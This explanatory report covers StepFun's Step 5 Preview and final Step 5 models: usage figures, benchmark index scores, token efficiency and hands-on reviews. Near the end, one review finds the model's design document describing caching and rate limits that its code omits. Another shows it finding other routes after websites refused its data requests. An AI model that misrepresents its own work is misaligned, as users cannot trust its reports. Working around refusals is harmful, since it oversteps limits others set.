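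CloudBase, Tencent's platform for app developers, handled two other previews differently. It took the preview of DeepSeek-V4-Flash offline on 27 September, and its *Notice on the Offline of DeepSeek-V4-Flash Preview Model* told customers to put the stable version's name in their code. For the preview of Tencent's own Hy4, it set a retirement date of 7 December, after which it redirects requests to the final Hy4. CloudBase's *Deprecated Models List* warns that such a switch can change the model's behaviour and price. The list also gives a retirement date of 2 November for the stable version of DeepSeek-V4-Flash, 36 days after the preview went offline, so a stable version may not last long either.

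StepFun's announcement of the final version, which 爱范儿 carried, gave no shutdown date for Step 5 Preview. 爱范儿 ran both versions for a review published a day after the release. StepFun could still close the preview's API later. Its older Step 3.5 Flash became unavailable on OpenRouter on 15 November, less than ten months after that model's release, when the last provider there stopped serving it. Customers who need the exact version of either model can download the weights.

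### The first trials

爱范儿's *体验完 Step 5 Preview，我发现阶跃重新坐上国产大模型主桌* (2026), a launch-day review, was almost entirely favourable. The reviewer used the model through Tencent's WorkBuddy, mostly to build things that run in a browser. Step 5 Preview made a board game with a computer opponent, a speedboat game set in Venice, and a scene of dozens of hot-air balloons with adjustable wind and sunlight. It also turned a casual photograph into a rough 3D model within minutes.

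Some other tasks were closer to office work. The model planned a seven-day trip to Guangzhou and Foshan for a strict vegetarian with limited money and stamina, and kept to all three conditions throughout. It also cleaned up a messy sales table and traced unprofitable orders to particular regions and product types.

The review is useful as a list of things the model can do, but it gives little idea of how often the model fails, because it describes one result per task and no failures. It compares the model directly with rivals only once, on a web page imitating a Mac desktop. The reviewer found the result more complete than earlier attempts by two DeepSeek models. 每日经济新闻 was more reserved on the same day, saying in its headline that putting the model to work in real settings would still take effort.

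The most common complaint was overlong reasoning. Artificial Analysis measured an average wait of 42 seconds before the preview began its answer, compared with 19 seconds for Step 3.7 Flash. In 爱范儿's later comparison, the preview took 71 minutes to build a virtual card table. StepFun accepted the criticism and said in its December announcement that the final version had eased the "thunderous thinking" developers had complained about.

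### How much people used it on OpenRouter

Step 5 Preview arrived on OpenRouter on 8 October and became popular within days. On 10 October, 东方财富网's *阶跃最新基座模型登上OpenRouter全球第一 10月15日开源* (2026) reported in its headline that the model was first in the world on OpenRouter. That ranking came from the site's Trending list, and the model was second by tokens processed that day.

The weekly figures come from 宋, a reporter at 每日经济新闻, who published them in *再度包揽全球前五！中国AI大模型周调用量环比增长50.96%* (2026) and, a week later, in *最新全球AI大模型每周Token调用榜出炉！阶跃星辰Step 5 Preview跻身全球前三，DeepSeek V4 Flash正式版跌出榜单* (2026).

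| Week | Tokens | Rank | Share of OpenRouter's total | Average per day available |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5–11 October | 8.84 trillion | 4th | 5% | 2.2 trillion |
| 12–18 October | 11.5 trillion | 3rd | 7% | 1.6 trillion |

宋 reported that use grew 30% in the second week. But the model was available for only four days of the first week, so average daily use fell by about a quarter.

智东西 reported 18.8 trillion tokens for the seven days to 15 October, which is hard to reconcile with these figures. 宋's two weeks add up to 20.3 trillion, which would leave only 1.5 trillion for 8 October and the three days from 16 to 18 October. Daily use would have had to fall by more than 80% as soon as StepFun published the weights. Very few customers could have moved to their own servers that quickly, so the two sources probably counted differently.

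Some of the early traffic probably came from curiosity. 张 (2026), in *周Token消耗榜丨阶跃星辰冲进前四，DeepSeek一个模*, noted that StepFun had promoted the model to developers beforehand and that interest in several slightly older models was already fading. Solar Pro 4, a Korean model, had entered and left the top 20 within three weeks.

### Tokens, users and revenue

Relatively few users can produce a large token count. The 50-step agent task described under pricing takes about 3.5 million tokens, so 11.5 trillion tokens is about 3.3 million such tasks. About 23,000 people running 20 tasks a day could produce that many. If every request were a short question and answer of 1,000 tokens, the same total would be 11.5 billion questions.

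The real traffic was probably much closer to the first case. In an early count, OpenRouter found that OpenClaw, an agent people control from their messaging apps, had sent the model 107 billion tokens. That was more than ten times as many as the next public app, which was also an agent.

Revenue depends mainly on how much of the input was cached. If 70% of all tokens were cached input, as in Artificial Analysis' blended price, the traffic of 12–18 October was worth about $5.8 million at the launch prices. If 95% were cached, as in the 50-step task, it was worth about $1.4 million. StepFun's 2026 revenue forecast averages roughly $3.4 million a week, so even the lower figure is substantial.

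A model can bring in more money from fewer tokens. Claude Opus 5.5, which Anthropic released three days after Step 5 Preview, ranked eighth on OpenRouter in the week to 11 October with 5.02 trillion tokens. It costs $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens. If its cached input also cost at least four times as much as StepFun's and the two models had a similar mix of tokens, it brought in more than twice as much money as Step 5 Preview.

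Free access can also push a model up the rankings. StepFun had offered Step 3.5 Flash for free on OpenRouter, and a free version of Tencent's Hy3 led the weekly list in July. OpenRouter listed Step 5 Preview at StepFun's normal prices, so its rank probably reflects paid use. The free trial in WorkBuddy began on 15 October, too late to explain its first-week rank.

OpenRouter is also only one marketplace, and its figures exclude anyone who buys directly from a developer, including StepFun's own API customers and most large companies that use Claude or GPT.

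### Why 40 is better than 44

StepFun announced a score of 44 in September and 40 in December. Artificial Analysis had rebuilt the index with harder tests in between, so the lower score doesn't necessarily mean the model got worse.

| | Version 4.3 | Version 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Step 5 Preview | 44 | 29 |
| Step 5 | no score | 40 |

Only the right-hand column compares the two models on the same version, and there the final version leads by 11 points.

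The 40 can't be reliably converted into an old score, because each model gains or loses a different amount when the tests change. It is therefore not valid to add the 15 points that the preview lost, which gives 55, or to multiply by 44/29, which gives 61. Both results are above September's top score of 53.

Four of the nine tests have published results for both versions. Gulu (2026), in *实测阶跃STEP-5*, a review by the technology outlet 光锥智能, gives StepFun's figures. Multiplying each improvement by the test's weight shows how much it added to the index:

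| Test | Step 5 Preview | Step 5 | Index points gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierCode 2.0 | 11.6% | 25.1% | 2.0 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.1 | 33.8% | 44.4% | 1.1 |
| AutomationBench-AA | 51% | 65.5% | 0.7 |
| AA-Briefcase v1.1 | 1,421 Elo | 1,479 Elo | 0.4 |
| The other five tests | – | – | about 6.8 |

The improvement on FrontierCode is the most impressive. The score more than doubled, and a gain of 13.5 percentage points on 132 tasks is too large to attribute to chance. The Terminal-Bench gain is less certain, because a different set of tasks could have made it noticeably larger or smaller. The Terminal-Bench percentages are consistent with three attempts at each of the 66 tasks, with 67 successes for the preview and 88 for the final version.

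The final version's 58-point Elo lead over the preview on AA-Briefcase means judges would prefer its work about 58% of the time. This is a modest improvement on a test where the preview was already fairly strong.

More than half of the 11 points came from the other five tests, which cover factual knowledge, long documents, academic questions, physics and scientific computing. The model must have improved on these by an average of about 12 percentage points. Some of the gain could come from caution. In the factual test, some questions are ones a model cannot answer correctly. If the share of these to which it gave false answers fell by 40 percentage points, its index score would rise by two points without the model knowing anything new.

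### How 38% and 53% can both be true

Step 5 used 38% fewer output tokens than the preview in total over the whole index, but 53% fewer per task. The per-task figure compares weighted averages, which Artificial Analysis calculates the same way as cost per task. Long tasks dominate those averages, while a test with thousands of short questions can make up much of the total.

An imaginary index with two equally weighted tests gives almost exactly the published percentages. The first test has 100 long tasks, and the second has 5,000 short questions:

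| | Preview | Final version | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per long task | 100,000 | 46,000 | −54% |
| Tokens per short question | 2,000 | 1,560 | −22% |
| Total for both tests | 20 million | 12.4 million | −38% |
| Weighted average per task | 51,000 | 23,780 | −53% |

So the final version probably saved proportionally more on long tasks than on short ones. StepFun's figures for individual tests are consistent with this, with output down 63% in Terminal-Bench and 47% in AA-Briefcase. The 53% figure is more relevant to someone who runs agents.

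The cost per task fell by only 36% because most of the cost is input. Output made up at most about a quarter of the preview's $2.35 per task, so halving the output could save no more than about 14% of the total. The rest of the saving must have come from input, which shrinks when the model writes less because there is less history to resend.

### What the gain suggests about training

Both versions have the same size and basic architecture, so the gain most likely came from further training. Comments by StepFun's chief scientist, Zhang Xiangyu, also suggest this.

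爱范儿 reported that Zhu Yibo, StepFun's co-founder and chief technology officer, called reducing token use one of the highest priorities for Step 5. Zhu considers a model fast only if it finishes the task quickly.

A developer can train a model by rewarding both success and brevity. Suppose the model earns 1 point for completing a task and loses 0.1 for every 100,000 tokens it writes. A success after 300,000 tokens earns 0.7, and a success after 100,000 earns 0.9. Over many tasks, the model learns to leave out reasoning that doesn't help. If the deduction is too large, it also learns to stop before the work is finished. StepFun's announcement does not name its method, so this is only one it might have used.

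Gaining 11 points in ten weeks is impressive, but a finished model would probably gain less from ten weeks of extra training. StepFun called the September version a preview, and may have released it with much of the planned training still to come. The company also concentrated on software engineering, tool use and professional work, the skills that the new index weights most heavily.

A model's score when its weights are published is a poor upper limit on what people may eventually do with them. If the preview's base could support a score of 40, other developers may be able to get more out of it than StepFun had by September. They would need a lot of computing power and suitable training tasks of their own, since StepFun kept its tasks private.

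### First among models under a trillion parameters

StepFun's claim to first place covers only models known to have fewer than a trillion parameters. Yicai omitted the word "known" from its headline but kept it in the article.

Gulu ranks Step 5 14th overall. The claim can still be true if the 13 entries ahead of it are all either larger or of undisclosed size. Most leading American developers don't disclose the size of their models, and some of those models could well have fewer than a trillion parameters. The claim is therefore best read as covering only open models and the few proprietary ones with a published size. Step 5 is one of these proprietary models, since StepFun has disclosed its size but not released its weights.

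A trillion is also StepFun's own dividing line. Artificial Analysis' largest size class would put Step 5 together with the much larger Kimi K3.

Comparing models by total size mainly helps people who run them on their own hardware, which they cannot yet do with Step 5. API customers have little reason to care how much memory StepFun needs to run the model.

The preview's 25th place and the final version's 14th also can't be compared directly, because the preview was ranked among 200 entries with similar prices, while Gulu gives the final version's place on the overall list.

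### The December reviews

爱范儿 tested the two versions with the same instructions, tools and harness, which makes its comparison more useful than the September trials.

| Task | Step 5 Preview | Step 5 | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virtual card table | 71 min | 14 min 38 s | 79% |
| Two pixel-art islands joined by a bridge | 47 min 34 s | 15 min 38 s | 67% |

The reviewer also found that the final version's work was more consistent in style and followed the instructions more closely. These are only two tasks, and faster servers could account for some of the time saved, but the shorter times agree with Artificial Analysis' token counts.

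Step 5 lets users choose among four levels of reasoning. It took 22 seconds and 2,019 output tokens to draw a pelican on a bicycle at the lowest level, and 90 seconds and 8,493 tokens at the highest. The reviewer thought the lowest level was good enough for many simple tasks.

In a harder test, the model had to turn Guangzhou's Haizhu district into a giant walking robot, using real map data. It worked without help for 37 minutes, called tools 83 times and met all eight criteria the reviewer had set in advance. It wrote only 62,416 tokens, which cost about 17 cents, and probably spent most of the time downloading data and checking the animation. When websites refused three of its data requests, it found another way to get the data. That persistence was useful here, but a company would want limits on what an agent may do after a refusal.

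Gulu's review is more critical and gives more detail about the model's shortcomings. Step 5 built an accurate animation of a V8 engine and a guide to German classical philosophy. Gulu checked every factual statement in the guide and found nothing invented. The model then wrote a short-video app in about ten minutes, and Gulu tested whether its "like" button could handle many users at once. When 100 people each sent five likes for the same video, the app correctly accepted 100 likes and rejected the other 400.

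The app's design document also included several measures for handling heavy traffic, such as a cache for popular data and limits on requests. None of them existed in the code, and every request for the video feed went straight to the database. Someone trying the app as its only user would not have noticed. Gulu concluded that the model is quick and dependable when someone breaks the job into clear parts, but may skip work in places the user cannot see.

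Gulu suspected that the low number of active parameters was the cause. One test cannot establish that, because training and instructions also affect whether a model carries out its own plan. Checking the finished code against the plan is sensible whatever the cause.

### Early users, price and weights

On 23 November, an early version of Step 5 appeared anonymously on the coding platforms Qoder and OpenCode under the name HungerG. It reached 1.2 trillion tokens in a day on OpenCode, the third-highest total there, according to Gulu. StepFun revealed a week later that the model was its own. Anonymity helps keep a company's reputation from influencing users' opinions. But companies usually offer such test models for free, so the traffic is a weak guide to how many people will pay.

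The final version has the same input and output prices as the preview, and new users get 15 yuan of credit. Gulu's tests used up that credit and 5% of the cheapest subscription's monthly allowance.

Customers can use Step 5 through StepFun's platform, OpenRouter, Alibaba's and Tencent's cloud services, and several coding tools. StepFun has still not set a date for publishing the weights. Until it releases them, a company that must keep its data on its own servers can use only the preview, which is less capable and writes about twice as much per task.
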